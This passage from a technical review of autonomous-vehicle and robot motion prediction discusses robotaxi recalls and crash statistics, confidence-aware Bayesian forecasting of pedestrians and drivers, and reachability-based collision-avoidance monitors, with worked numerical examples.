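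Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed and to treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal. It also removed the braking delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time.

### Recalls for other faults

Some driving errors that look like prediction failures have other causes. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 because they could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped for police hand signals. These are failures to recognise or follow traffic instructions, and a car could make them even if it predicted everyone else's movements perfectly. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report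 26E044* (2026) covers a perception fault in software that may not detect heavy smoke.

A recall by Avride in August 2026 is harder to classify. According to the defect summary in *Ads software may cause unexpected vehicle movement* (2026), Avride's software could change lanes or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. The summary doesn't give a cause. The software might predict that others will make room, but it might also fail to detect them or plan with too small a margin. According to Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059*, NHTSA had opened an investigation citing 21 incidents reported between December 2025 and April 2026.

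A predictor can also cause a crash by wrongly predicting a collision, so making it predict danger more often can cause some crashes while preventing others. In a March 2025 filing, Zoox describes a test car that "incorrectly anticipated a collision" in San Francisco in April 2024, when a motorcycle came up quickly from behind and moved across the lane. The car braked harder than necessary, and the motorcycle ran into it.

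### How often driverless cars crash

Despite these cases, Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, reports a much lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers. In its own analysis, it compared 271.3 million miles of driving without a human driver, up to June 2026, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 estimated for human drivers. The rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower.

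The results by crash type are more relevant to prediction. The table gives the number of injury crashes of each type, regardless of fault.

| Crash type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 |

Driving through an intersection depends heavily on predicting what others will do, so the low figure there suggests that Waymo's prediction errors seldom injure anyone at intersections. The forecasts may still be poorly calibrated, because a cautious planner, fast reactions and good sensors could produce the same result with a poor predictor. The rear-end figure has improved least, but it includes crashes in which other drivers ran into a Waymo car.

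Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison with human drivers is possible. Human drivers fail to report many crashes, so the company adjusts the human injury rate upward using a national estimate that may not fit its cities. The human figures also exclude freeways.

An independent study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports the general finding. It examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall crash rate was 71% lower in Los Angeles but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

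The study gives no crash rate for Cruise or Zoox because companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Waymo's record does not show how safe the other companies' cars are.

Waymo's average crash rate over 271 million miles is a less reliable guide to the future than one would expect from so much driving. Waymo calculates its margins of error with methods that treat crashes as independent, but the two collisions with the pickup had the same cause. A few such pairs would hardly change the average, but a faulty update that reached thousands of cars at once could change it much more, and mileage driven with older software would be of little use in predicting that.

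### What recall reports cannot show about frequency

A recall report states how many vehicles had the faulty software. The Zoox report lists 270 vehicles and "100%" as defective because all of them ran that software, but it describes only one crash. Estimating how often the fault causes a crash would require knowing how many times the cars met a similar situation, which companies rarely publish.

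Cruise's figure of one incident in 123,560 left turns comes closest to a failure rate, but it rests on a single event, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1 in 22,000 turns to 1 in 4.9 million. The figure also includes turns with no oncoming traffic, so it doesn't measure how often the software fails when a speeding car approaches in the right-turn lane. Such encounters are rare, but the software might fail in a large share of them.

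Most overconfident forecasts never appear in a recall report. If a predictor assigns zero probability to a pedestrian turning, and the pedestrian turns where there is plenty of room, there is no crash to investigate. The same error could cause harm in a tighter space.

A single crash usually cannot prove that a forecast was overconfident. Even a perfectly calibrated predictor will be wrong about roughly one in 1,000 events it rates 99.9% likely, and a fleet makes millions of forecasts. To distinguish overconfidence from bad luck, investigators would need to collect all the forecasts made with similar confidence and count how many were wrong. Zoox may have done this with its own data, but its recall report doesn't include such a count.

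The number of recalls also depends on what companies and regulators choose to treat as a defect, so a company that files readily may have more recalls than a less careful one. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), a longer version of the left-turn filing, explains that NHTSA suggested a recall as the way to inform the public and that Cruise agreed "in deference to the agency's position". Before it filed its March 2025 report, Zoox maintained that its unnecessary braking was not a defect.

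A company's statement that it has corrected a fault may also be wrong. Waymo updated its software and recalled 3,067 vehicles because they failed to stop for school buses. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that violations continued and that NHTSA was investigating in November 2026. Stopping for a school bus depends on following a traffic rule rather than on prediction, but the same caution applies to prediction faults. The evidence that the new software would have avoided the crashes above comes mainly from the companies' own tests.

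## Estimating during operation how far to trust the model

Before the Tempe crash and the Cruise bus collision, the other road user was already moving differently than the software had forecast. A robot can check for such errors by comparing what a person does with what its model predicted, and widen its forecasts when the two disagree. Fisac and colleagues built this check into the quadcopter used in the room-crossing experiments. Their method keeps the robot's existing model of the person and re-estimates one number in it, β, after every step the person takes.

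### Confidence in the model

Fisac and colleagues treat β as confidence in the model, not as a measure of the person's rationality, so its value can change while the person is walking. Someone who turns to avoid a spill that the robot cannot detect is as rational as before, but the model no longer explains what they do.

The robot therefore keeps a belief about β, which is a probability for each of about ten values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. After each action it observes, it updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

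new belief in β = P(action | β) × old belief in β ÷ the sum of P(action | β) × old belief over all values of β

The belief about β shifts toward high values when an action scores well under the model and toward low values when it scores poorly.

Suppose a person can either step directly towards their goal (value 0) or take a detour (value −1). For simplicity, the robot considers only two values of β. The person then takes the detour.

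| | β = 10 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the detour | 99% | 1% |
| Probability of a detour | 0.0045% | 48.8% |
| Belief × probability | 0.0045% | 0.49% |
| Belief after the detour | 0.9% | 99.1% |

A single detour lowers the probability that β = 10 from 99% to about 1%, because a detour is more than 10,000 times as likely under the low value of β.

To forecast the next step, the robot averages the two predictions, weighting each by its belief. The average chance of a detour was 0.49% before the first detour (the sum of the third row) and 48% after it. If the robot's route passes through the spot where a detour would take the person, a planner with a 1% limit accepts the route before the first detour and rejects it afterwards. Averaging also matters while the model still fits, because a robot that used only its most probable value, β = 10, would have put the chance of the first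 detour at 1 in 22,000, about 100 times lower than the average.

Confidence in the model recovers much more slowly than it drops. A direct step is only about twice as likely under β = 10 as under β = 0.05, so the person has to take 13 direct steps before the predicted chance of another detour falls below 1%.

With ten values of β instead of two, the belief can also settle between the extremes. If someone takes the detour about one time in five, the best-fitting β is 1.4, and the belief concentrates on the listed value closest to that.

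A robot can partly compensate for a goal missing from its model by updating its beliefs about β and the person's goal together. In the earlier example, a robot whose model included only goals A and B assigned A a probability of 99.99% after the person took three steps towards C. A β of zero is equivalent to the random wandering in that example. If the robot had initially given wandering a probability of 1% and split the rest between A and B, the same three steps would have raised the probability of wandering to 83%. C would still be missing from the model, but the robot would no longer plan as if the person were certain to go to A.

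### Letting old evidence fade

Without a way to forget old observations, the robot would be slow to detect a change after a long stretch of predictable behaviour. After 100 direct steps, the person would have to take eight detours in a row before the low value of β became more likely than β = 10.

Fisac and colleagues avoid this by shifting the belief slightly towards equal probabilities after each observation, so that older evidence counts for less. If the robot in the example shifts its belief 1% of the way at each step, its belief in β = 0.05 levels off at about 1%, however long the person walks straight. The table above starts from that belief, so one detour is always enough to make the robot cautious.

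Fading too fast makes the robot too cautious. If it shifted its belief by 3% at each step, the predicted chance of a detour would never fall below about 1.5%, so a planner with a 1% limit would reject the route even if the person had walked straight for an hour.

### Why the collision estimate is too optimistic

The quadcopter cannot follow a planned path exactly, so the planner also has to allow for tracking errors. Before the flight, the program FaSTrack calculates the furthest the quadcopter can stray from its plan under the worst disturbance allowed. The planner enlarges the keep-out square around the person by that distance, and uses the probability that the person is anywhere in the enlarged area as the collision risk at that moment. This estimate is cautious for a single moment because it assumes the worst possible tracking error.

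The planner estimates the collision risk of a whole route as the largest risk at any single moment. The exact risk depends on the probabilities of the person's complete walks, which take too long to calculate during flight, so the planner uses separate maps of the person's position at each moment. Its estimate is never higher than the exact risk, and it may be lower, because a collision could also happen at other moments along the route.

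Suppose there is a 0.9% chance that the person turns left and meets the robot after one second, and a 0.9% chance that they turn right and meet it after three seconds. The planner calculates a risk of 0.9% and accepts the route, although its own forecast implies a risk of 1.8%. If the same turn led to a collision at both moments, 0.9% would be correct.

The estimate is therefore close when the forecast contains a few distinct paths, but it can be much too low when the paths are many and scattered. A low β scatters the forecast, so the planner may underestimate the risk most when the model fits worst. Treating the moments as independent would usually overstate the risk, because a person who is clear of the robot at one moment is usually clear of it at the next. Fisac and colleagues rejected this assumption as unrealistic and too conservative.

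The 2018 paper states that the flown routes will be collision-free with arbitrarily high probability. The journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), adds "to a good approximation", which is more accurate.

### A test on 48 recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues used motion capture to record 48 walks by 16 people, with 16 walks in each of three settings. They replayed every walk against three simulated quadcopters, one that inferred β and two that kept it fixed, at 0.05 and 10 respectively. For each run, they measured how close the quadcopter came to the person and how long it took to reach its goal.

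| Setting | Closest distance | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Goal known, path clear | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Spill that the robot does not know about | Greater with inferred β | Shorter with inferred β |
| Two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with inferred β |

Inference improved both safety and speed around the spill, but only speed with the unknown goal. The safety measure may have hidden a difference there, because it records only the closest approach over the whole walk. If that approach happened on the way to one of the two known goals, the measure would not reflect safety on the third leg.

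A robot with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people at the spill than a robot that inferred β, even though the low value meant that it treated its model as unreliable throughout. This is probably because a forecast with a very low β treats every step as a new random choice, and so predicts that the person will stay near their current position. Suppose the forecast covers two seconds in four half-metre steps, each in one of eight equally likely directions. The chance that the person takes all four steps in a given direction is 1 in 4,096, far below the 1% limit. The robot could therefore plan to cross a spot 2 metres ahead of a person who is walking straight towards that spot. An inferred β can settle at a middling value, which spreads the forecast while still moving it towards the person's goal.

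The test does not show whether a well-chosen fixed value would do as well, because Fisac and colleagues tested no fixed value between 0.05 and 10, such as 1. They describe those two values as opposite ends of a spectrum. The people in the recordings also could not react to the quadcopter, and 16 walks per setting is a small sample. Distance and travel time do not measure calibration, so the results do not establish that events predicted with 1% probability happen 1% of the time.

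### Drivers and groups of people

*Practical Algorithms for Reliable Autonomy* (Fridovich-Keil, 2020) later applied the method to cars, with examples including a driver who swerves around a pothole and one who turns away from the only goal in the model. As with pedestrians, the inferred forecast widens when the driver leaves the expected path.

*Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022) shows a quadcopter with β fixed at 20 colliding with a pedestrian, and one that infers β avoiding a pedestrian who turns unexpectedly. These examples are illustrations and do not give a collision rate.

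Groups are harder to predict because people react to each other. Fisac and colleagues point out that the number of combined positions grows exponentially with the number of people. If each person could be in any of 1,000 places, three people would have a billion possible arrangements. Bajcsy describes a system that avoids this growth by forecasting each person separately and treating their reactions to each other as model mismatch. In a demonstration with two people and two quadcopters, the people walked around each other, which the model had not predicted. The forecasts widened, and one quadcopter waited for a person to pass. In a simulation, five robots reached their goals safely among ten people.

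This approach saves computing time, but it makes the robot cautious whenever people interact. People interact constantly in a busy corridor, so β would stay low and the robot could freeze.

### Corrections that a robot cannot explain

A robot can also misinterpret people who are trying to teach it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied a robot arm that carries a cup while a person corrects its movements by pushing it. The arm has a list of things the person might care about, such as the cup's distance from the table, and each push changes the weights it gives them. If the person pushes the arm to keep the cup upright but the list contains only distance from the table, a standard learning program still changes the weight on distance. In one example, the arm moved back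 and forth erratically because it kept learning from pushes that had nothing to do with the table.

Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficient the push was. For each push, the program finds the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features in its list. It then calculates

estimated β = k ÷ (2λ × (strength of the actual push² − strength of the smallest push²))

Here k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is how strongly the person is assumed to dislike effort. A push straight down is a more efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table than a hard sideways push that happens to lower it slightly. If the person pushes with a strength of 5, the estimate of β is about 12 times as high when the same effect required a push of 4.8 as when it required a push of only 1.

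The researchers calibrated this estimate with recorded pushes from people they had told what to correct, so they knew the purpose of each push. The program uses those recordings to convert β into a probability that the push concerned something on its list. It changes its weights fully if that probability is near 1 and hardly at all if it is near 0.

A study with 12 participants and four tasks compared this program with one that learned from every push at full strength. In two tasks, the person corrected something on the robot's list, and the two programs performed about equally well. In the other two, the correction concerned something missing from the list. There, the program that estimated β avoided learning the wrong thing from the correction, though it did not learn what the person wanted. It came significantly closer to the desired behaviour than the other program, and participants reported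 fewer unwanted changes. Their ratings of whether the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly between the programs.

A separate study, in which 12 people guided the arm through the whole movement, revealed two ways the estimate can go wrong:

- The robot can be confident in a false explanation. People moved the cup so as to keep it away from their own body, which was not on the robot's list. Some of their paths also stayed away from a laptop, which was on the list, and the robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop.
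- The robot can lack confidence in a true explanation. When people wanted to keep the cup near the table, they lowered it gradually. The best path under the model drops the cup to table height at once, so a single demonstration looked like a poor attempt. The robot identified the right purpose only after combining all 12.

A longer list of possible purposes would leave fewer out, but it would make false explanations harder to detect, since some purpose on a long list will fit almost any single movement. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental difficulty and conclude that the robot needs more varied observations, so that no wrong explanation fits them all.

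### Faster forecasts on a graphics processor

The method of Fisac and colleagues calculates a probability for every place a person might be, at every future moment and for every value of β. This takes long enough that earlier real-world demonstrations used slow robots and at most two people, according to Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. They replace the full calculation with 8,192 simulated walkers. The program draws each walker's goal and value of β at random according to the robot's current belief, then chooses the walker's steps at random with the noisy-rationality formula. The predicted probability that the person will be in a given part of the room is the share of walkers there. A place with a 1% probability receives about 82 walkers, enough for a reasonable estimate.

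The walkers do not affect each other, so a graphics processor can move them all at once. The table gives the time for one forecast of one person, with five values of β and ten possible goals.

| Program | 2 steps ahead | 10 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, plain Python | 0.130 s | 2.493 s |
| Ordinary processor, compiled | 0.050 s | 0.229 s |
| Graphics processor, not compiled | 2.826 s | 3.253 s |
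| Graphics processor, compiled | 0.007 s | 0.008 s |

The fastest version runs on a graphics processor and produces about 125 forecasts a second, or one every 0.008 seconds. That is about 29 times as fast as compiled code on an ordinary processor, which takes 0.229 seconds per forecast. The 300-fold speed-up that Lu and colleagues report is relative to plain Python. The time saved over compiled code matters when the robot is moving. A person walking at 1.42 metres per second and a robot approaching at 1 metre per second get 55 centimetres closer while the compiled code makes one forecast, and 2 centimetres closer while the graphics processor does.

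The researchers then drove a wheeled robot around a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room with up to five people. With five people and 21 possible goals, the program made 11 forecasts a second and the robot averaged 0.7 metres per second. With two people and a different planner, it made 45 forecasts a second and the robot reached 1.1 metres per second.

At first the robot was too cautious around several people, because the forecasts of their movements covered most of the free space. The researchers solved this by ruling out fast movement for anyone the camera detected as standing still. That change brings back some of the overconfidence the method is meant to remove, since the forecast will be wrong whenever a standing person sets off. The planner also allowed more risk than Fisac and colleagues' planner, adding a large penalty to a route only where the predicted probability of a collision reached 10%.

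Lu and colleagues attribute the robot's near misses to errors in tracking people and to model mismatch. They also saw forecasts that passed through obstacles, and people who changed course because of the robot. They did not compare the robot with one that used a fixed β, so the experiments demonstrate speed but do not show that the method improves safety.

### Reacting only after the person deviates

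An inferred β measures how well the model has fit a person's behaviour so far, so it offers no protection against the first unexpected step. Suppose 5% of people turn aside at a certain point in a corridor to greet a colleague, and everyone walks straight up to that point. The robot in the earlier example will predict a 0.49% chance of a turn for each person, about a tenth of the true figure, because everything it has seen until then supports its model.

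The Zoox crash in Las Vegas may have been such a case. The other car approached the lane, as predicted, and then stopped. Its earlier movement would have supported the forecast, so an inferred β would probably have stayed high until the car began to slow down.

The robot also needs time to recognise a deviation. Bajcsy calculated the shortest time in which a robot could learn from a person's movement that its model didn't include their behaviour. On a map of a bookstore, it ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person started. A robot and a person approaching each other at 1 metre per second each would get 1.8 to 5.4 metres closer in that time.

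Faster computers can shorten only part of this delay, because even a perfect camera could not detect a turn before the person began it. The camera used by Lu and colleagues also tracked people only 30 times a second, so a program that made 125 forecasts a second would base most of them on measurements it had already used.

### What one number cannot distinguish

A low β can mean that a person is moving erratically or that they have a goal the model leaves out. The robot should predict different behaviour in each case, but the update does not distinguish them because it scores each step separately.

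Suppose a person can step forward, with a value of 0, or diagonally to the left or right, each with a value of −1. One person steps left three times to get around a spill. Another, distracted by a phone, steps left, right and left. Both sequences have the same probability under every value of β, so the robot ends up with the same belief about β. With β near 0.05, it predicts that each person has a 33% chance of stepping left next and the same chance of stepping right. That is reasonable for the person with the phone, but the person at the spill will almost certainly not step right until they have passed it.

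With a 1% limit, the planner avoids both sides in either case, so if there is plenty of room, the error mainly delays the robot. In a narrow corridor, the robot may have to choose the less dangerous side, and the forecast gives it no reason to prefer the right, even though the person at the spill is leaving that side free.

The mismatch may also have a cause other than the person's intentions. β can fall because the camera has misjudged someone's position, which better tracking would correct, or because the person is stepping aside for the robot, which calls for a model that includes reactions. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their estimate whether the list of purposes is incomplete or the noisy-rationality formula is wrong.

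A robot can still use its confidence estimate to decide when to do something other than widen its forecasts. Fisac and colleagues suggest using a fall in confidence to decide when to re-estimate other parts of the model, such as the person's walking speed, which their quadcopter already tracks as a running average. Bobu and colleagues propose that a robot could switch to a larger set of possible purposes, which needs more data and computing time, or stop and ask the person what they want.

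## Safety monitors that fall back on the worst case

When a robot can't rely on its forecast anymore, it can prepare for the worst the other agent could physically do. Doing this all the time would keep it from moving, so some designers leave worst-case reasoning to a separate safety monitor. The planner controls the robot as usual, and the monitor takes over only when the robot is about to enter a state where it might be unable to avoid a collision.

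### Overriding the planner at the last safe moment

The backward reachable tube is the set of states from which a collision is possible whatever the robot does, if the other agent acts in the worst way allowed. Under the rule Bajcsy describes, the robot carries out the planner's command while it is outside the tube and switches at the edge to the best evasive action, which the tube calculation also supplies. The rule works with any planner, even an unreliable neural network that steers from camera images, because it doesn't depend on how the planner chose its command.

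To find the tube, a program calculates a value V for every combination of the two agents' positions, headings and speeds:

V(x, t) = min over b, max over u, min over τ of ℓ(x(τ))

- x is the joint state of the robot and the other agent, and x(τ) is the state they reach at time τ.
- ℓ is the safety margin, such as the distance between the agents minus the distance at which they touch. It is negative in a collision.
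- The minimum over τ, from the present time t to the end of the horizon, picks out the most dangerous moment. A collision therefore counts even if the agents separate afterwards.
- The maximum over u means that the robot chooses its actions to make that moment as safe as possible.
- The minimum over b means that the other agent chooses its strategy to make that moment as dangerous as possible.

The tube consists of all states where V is zero or less. The other agent's strategy can respond to what the robot is doing now, but not to what it will do later. If the robot had to commit to all its actions in advance and the other agent could plan around them, many more states would count as unsafe.

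The program works backwards from the end of the horizon, where V equals ℓ. For each earlier moment, it finds the robot action that leads to the highest V after the other agent's most harmful response. V at that moment is the lower of that highest value and the current ℓ.

### How the assumed limits set the size of the tube

Suppose a robot car follows another car, both at 15 metres per second (34 mph), and the robot can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Stopping distance is speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration), so the robot needs 18.75 metres to stop. If the leader can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 14.06 metres, and the robot needs a gap of about 4.7 metres. If the leader brakes at no more than 2 metres per second squared, the robot can slow down faster than the leader, so it needs almost no gap.

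| Hardest braking assumed for the leader | Gap needed if the robot reacts at once | Gap needed if it reacts after half a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 0 m | 0.4 m |
| 6 m/s² | 0 m | 7.5 m |
| 7 m/s² | 2.7 m | 10.2 m |
| 8 m/s² | 4.7 m | 12.2 m |

At these speeds, the tube contains every gap up to the length in the table. Lowering the assumed limit from 8 to 2 shrinks the tube to almost nothing, so the robot can follow much more closely.

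The leader may brake harder than the monitor assumes. If the assumed limit is 2 m/s², the monitor lets the robot follow at 3.5 metres. If the leader then brakes at 8 m/s², the robot hits it at 3.75 metres per second (about 8 mph), even if the robot reacts at once. Correcting the limit at that moment doesn't help, because the robot is already inside the larger tube.

Designers still restrict the other agent's actions, because the full worst case rules out much ordinary driving. An oncoming car 1.5 metres to the side could cross that gap in under 0.8 seconds if it accelerated sideways at 5 metres per second squared. A monitor that guarded against this would stop a robot from passing the car on a narrow road with no room to move away. Bajcsy notes that worst-case reasoning suits an aircraft in gusty wind but is often too pessimistic about people, who rarely try to cause a crash.

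### A tube that grows when the model fails

Tian and colleagues shrink the tube while a driver behaves as their model predicts and enlarge it when the driver doesn't. Their monitor uses the leader and follower models described earlier, and estimates the driver's role and β together. It then calculates the tube in three steps:

1. It forecasts the driver's possible paths over the next two seconds, averaging over its beliefs about the role and β.
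2. It discards every path with a probability of 0.1% or less.
3. It finds the most extreme acceleration, braking and steering in the remaining paths, and assumes the driver could use any control within those limits at any moment.

For example, suppose the monitor considers 50 paths, and a low β makes them all about equally likely. If the monitor assigns a 1% probability to a low β, an unusual path gets about 0.02% (1% ÷ 50), and the monitor discards it. If the probability of a low β rises to 10%, the same path gets about 0.2%, and the monitor keeps it. Hard braking or a sharp turn in that path then enlarges the tube. In practice, the program calculates tubes for various limits in advance and looks up the right one while driving.

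The researchers tested the monitor in simulations of merging into a roundabout and changing lanes on a highway, with 20 interactions for each type of driver. "Modelled" drivers followed the game model, "noisy" drivers followed it imperfectly, and "distracted" drivers held their controls constant whatever the robot did. The robot's planner always assumed the human would follow, so the monitor also had to compensate for errors in the planner's model. The table shows the average number of time steps the monitor spent in control.

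| Driver | Roundabout, full tube | Roundabout, adjusted tube | Highway, full tube | Highway, adjusted tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

No collisions occurred with either tube. In the roundabout with modelled drivers, the adjusted tube cut overrides by 80%. (The paper's text gives the reduction as about 20%, which seems to be the difference between the two figures rather than the relative change.) The robot's reward, a measure of how well it achieved its planning goals, rose by 28%. With distracted drivers, the adjusted tube grew almost to full size and the benefit disappeared.

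Tian and colleagues then removed the estimate of β, so that the monitor inferred the driver's role but always relied on the game model. With distracted drivers in the roundabout, this monitor took control for only 11.3 time steps on average, and the robot collided in 25% of interactions (5 of 20). The version that estimated β had no collisions. This is good evidence that a restricted tube needs some check on the model, although zero collisions in 20 interactions is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%.

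A third version estimated β but used a model in which people do not react to the robot. It had no collisions with modelled drivers but took control for 24.7 time steps, about as many as the full tube. Cooperative drivers kept reacting in ways the model did not predict, so confidence in the model stayed low.

The distracted drivers were a fairly easy test because they ignored the robot from the start, which gave the monitor time to detect this. A driver who slows as if to yield and then accelerates would be harder to handle, because the robot might already be in the driver's path when the tube grew again.

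### Real drivers enter the tube too

The researchers also replayed 200 recorded encounters between pairs of human-driven cars, treating one car in each pair as the robot. They compared the full and adjusted tubes with a third, calculated in hindsight from the most extreme controls the other driver used over the next two seconds. This third tube is the smallest their method could produce that still included everything the driver did.

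The adjusted tube was much closer in size to the hindsight tube than the full tube was, and the recorded cars entered the adjusted tube in fewer encounters than the full tube. But they sometimes entered even the hindsight tube, the smallest of the three. One reason is that the calculation lets the other driver use the most extreme braking or steering from the whole two seconds at the worst possible moment. Another is that it treats the driver as trying to collide. A robot that stayed out of even the hindsight tube would therefore be more cautious than these drivers.

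The replay measures how often the monitor would interfere with normal driving, but it cannot show whether the monitor would prevent collisions. The recorded drivers could not react to an override, and the researchers stopped each replay once a car entered the tube.

### Using the model only to rule actions out

A wrong initial belief about someone's goal can also make a forecast too narrow. *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) limits this problem by using the model only to rule out very unlikely actions. The predictor treats all the remaining actions as equally possible and finds every place the person could reach with them. The robot avoids all those places.

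Suppose a person is walking straight ahead to a goal, C, that the model leaves out. The model includes only goals A and B, which are 45 degrees to the person's left and right. It gives the person's heading a normal distribution centred on the direction of A or B, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. Walking straight ahead is fairly likely at each step, whether the distribution is centred on A or B. But in an ordinary Bayesian forecast, the deviations average out. Over 12 steps, the average heading has a standard deviation of only about 13 degrees, so a straight path is roughly 3.5 standard deviations from the path to either goal. The forecast therefore gives little probability to the space between A and B.

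The cut-off method keeps that space because it applies the cut-off to each step separately and never multiplies the probabilities together. In their simulations, the researchers set the cut-off at a probability density of 0.02 per radian. Even if the robot were certain that the person was going to A, it would rule out only headings more than about 114 degrees from the direction of A, so a wrong belief about the goal does little harm.

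The predictor still learns from the person's movements. It tracks how the robot's belief would change along each possible path, so it doesn't, for example, treat someone who has taken several steps towards A as if they were choosing a goal afresh.

In an earlier version of the work, Bansal and colleagues give the condition for this protection, which is that every action whose true probability passes the cut-off must also pass it under the robot's current belief. The forecast then contains every place the person can reach through such actions. If the cut-off is too high, the condition can fail. With a cut-off of 0.2 instead of 0.02, a robot certain of A would rule out headings more than about 61 degrees from A, including the direction of B.

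Bajcsy's thesis reports simulations of people who moved more or less randomly, walked to goals missing from the model or avoided obstacles missing from it. As people's behaviour departed further from the model, the Bayesian forecast contained their true positions less often, while the cut-off forecast stayed more reliable. In the tests of random movement, the cut-off forecast covered about 45% of the area the person could physically reach, roughly twice as much as the Bayesian one.

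The researchers also tried three kinds of forecast on a small wheeled robot while a person walked between the two listed goals. With the Bayesian forecast, the robot and the person collided. With the full worst-case forecast, the robot left the test area to avoid the person. With the cut-off forecast, it adjusted course early and passed safely. These were demonstrations, so they do not give a collision rate.

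This method uses a forward reachable set, which contains the places the person could go. A backward tube also accounts for the robot's ability to respond along the way. In the braking example, a robot committed to holding 15 metres per second for three seconds would need a gap of 31 metres, in case the leader braked at 8 metres per second squared. The backward tube requires only 4.7 metres because the robot can start braking when the leader does. Frequent replanning reduces this difference, but each new plan must still avoid the whole forward set.

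### Extending the method to neural predictors

Neural predictors make these calculations harder because their forecasts depend on the road layout and surrounding traffic, so a program cannot compute a forward reachable tube for every situation in advance. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) addresses this with a second neural network, trained to approximate the tube for any starting speed and any range of steering and acceleration within set bounds. The problem has 14 dimensions, while traditional methods can usually handle about six. The trained network can check for a collision in about 0.004 seconds.

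The predictor, Trajectron++, gives a normal distribution for the other driver's steering and acceleration. The method divides the variance by β, which is 1 when the predictor is predicting well and can fall to 0.03 when the driver does something to which it assigned a low probability. At 0.03, the standard deviation is 5.8 times its original value.

Nakamura and Bansal tested the method on two recorded scenes where they expected the predictor to do badly. In one, a car made a U-turn from the rightmost lane. In the other, a driver entered an intersection without yielding. The simulated robot car approached at 21 metres per second.

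| | Distance to stop line when the robot found a possible collision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| U-turn, original forecast | 10.5 m | Collision despite maximum braking |
| U-turn, adjusted forecast | 52.5 m | Stopped before the line |
| Failure to yield, original forecast | 5.8 m | Collision despite maximum braking |
| Failure to yield, adjusted forecast | 47.8 m | Stopped before the line |

In both scenes, the adjustment gave the robot about two more seconds. Stopping from 21 metres per second takes 22 metres even at the maximum braking of 10 metres per second squared, so the original forecasts revealed the danger too late.

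These results show that the method can work, but not how reliably. The researchers chose the minimum β by hand to keep the robot safe in these two scenes without making it too cautious, and they did not report how often the same setting would cause unnecessary braking elsewhere.

The method also never falls back on the full worst case. To calculate the tube, it keeps only the middle 7.5% of the distribution for steering and for acceleration. At the lowest confidence, that range extends about 0.54 original standard deviations to either side of the forecast. Under the original forecast, steering and acceleration each had only a 41% chance of falling in this range. The tube is wider than this figure suggests, because it allows the driver to stay at the edge of the range for the full three seconds. But a driver who brakes or turns much harder than predicted can still leave it.

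More recent designs differ in how much evidence they require before they stop assuming the worst case. *Interaction-Aware Predictive Environmental Control Barrier Function for Emergency Lane Change* (2026) describes a controller that guards against the worst prediction from several models of the other driver. It switches to a forecast corrected by observation only after its estimates have settled and that forecast confirms that the driver is braking. The controller therefore doesn't count on the driver yielding before there is any sign of it, but a driver who has started to brake can still change their mind.

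*SanDRA* (2025), a system in which a large language model makes driving decisions, uses the most likely trajectories of other vehicles to account for interactions with them. It uses a broader set of possible positions to determine which states the car must avoid, so an error in the most likely trajectories doesn't make a forbidden state acceptable.

### What the guarantee assumes

A safety monitor's guarantee holds only if its model and its assumptions about uncertainty are correct, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out. Even the full worst case depends on limits that someone has to choose. If a wet road halves the braking of both cars in the earlier example, the necessary gap doubles from 4.7 to 9.4 metres. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) addresses this problem in car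 racing by making the tube depend on tyre grip and track shape, but the system still needs a value for the grip.

SanDRA's models cover what other road users can legally do rather than everything they can physically do. The models may therefore not cover a driver who breaks the law, like the speeding driver in Cruise's left-turn crash.

Other limits depend on how the software classifies an object. A monitor that treated unidentified objects as stationary, as Uber's software did in Tempe, would not account for a person walking towards the car's path.

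The monitor also needs accurate measurements. Tian and colleagues assume that the robot has exact information about the state of both cars. If the leader in the braking example is travelling at 14 metres per second but the sensors measure 15, the robot needs a gap of 6.5 metres instead of 4.7. A monitor also offers no protection from an object the sensors miss.

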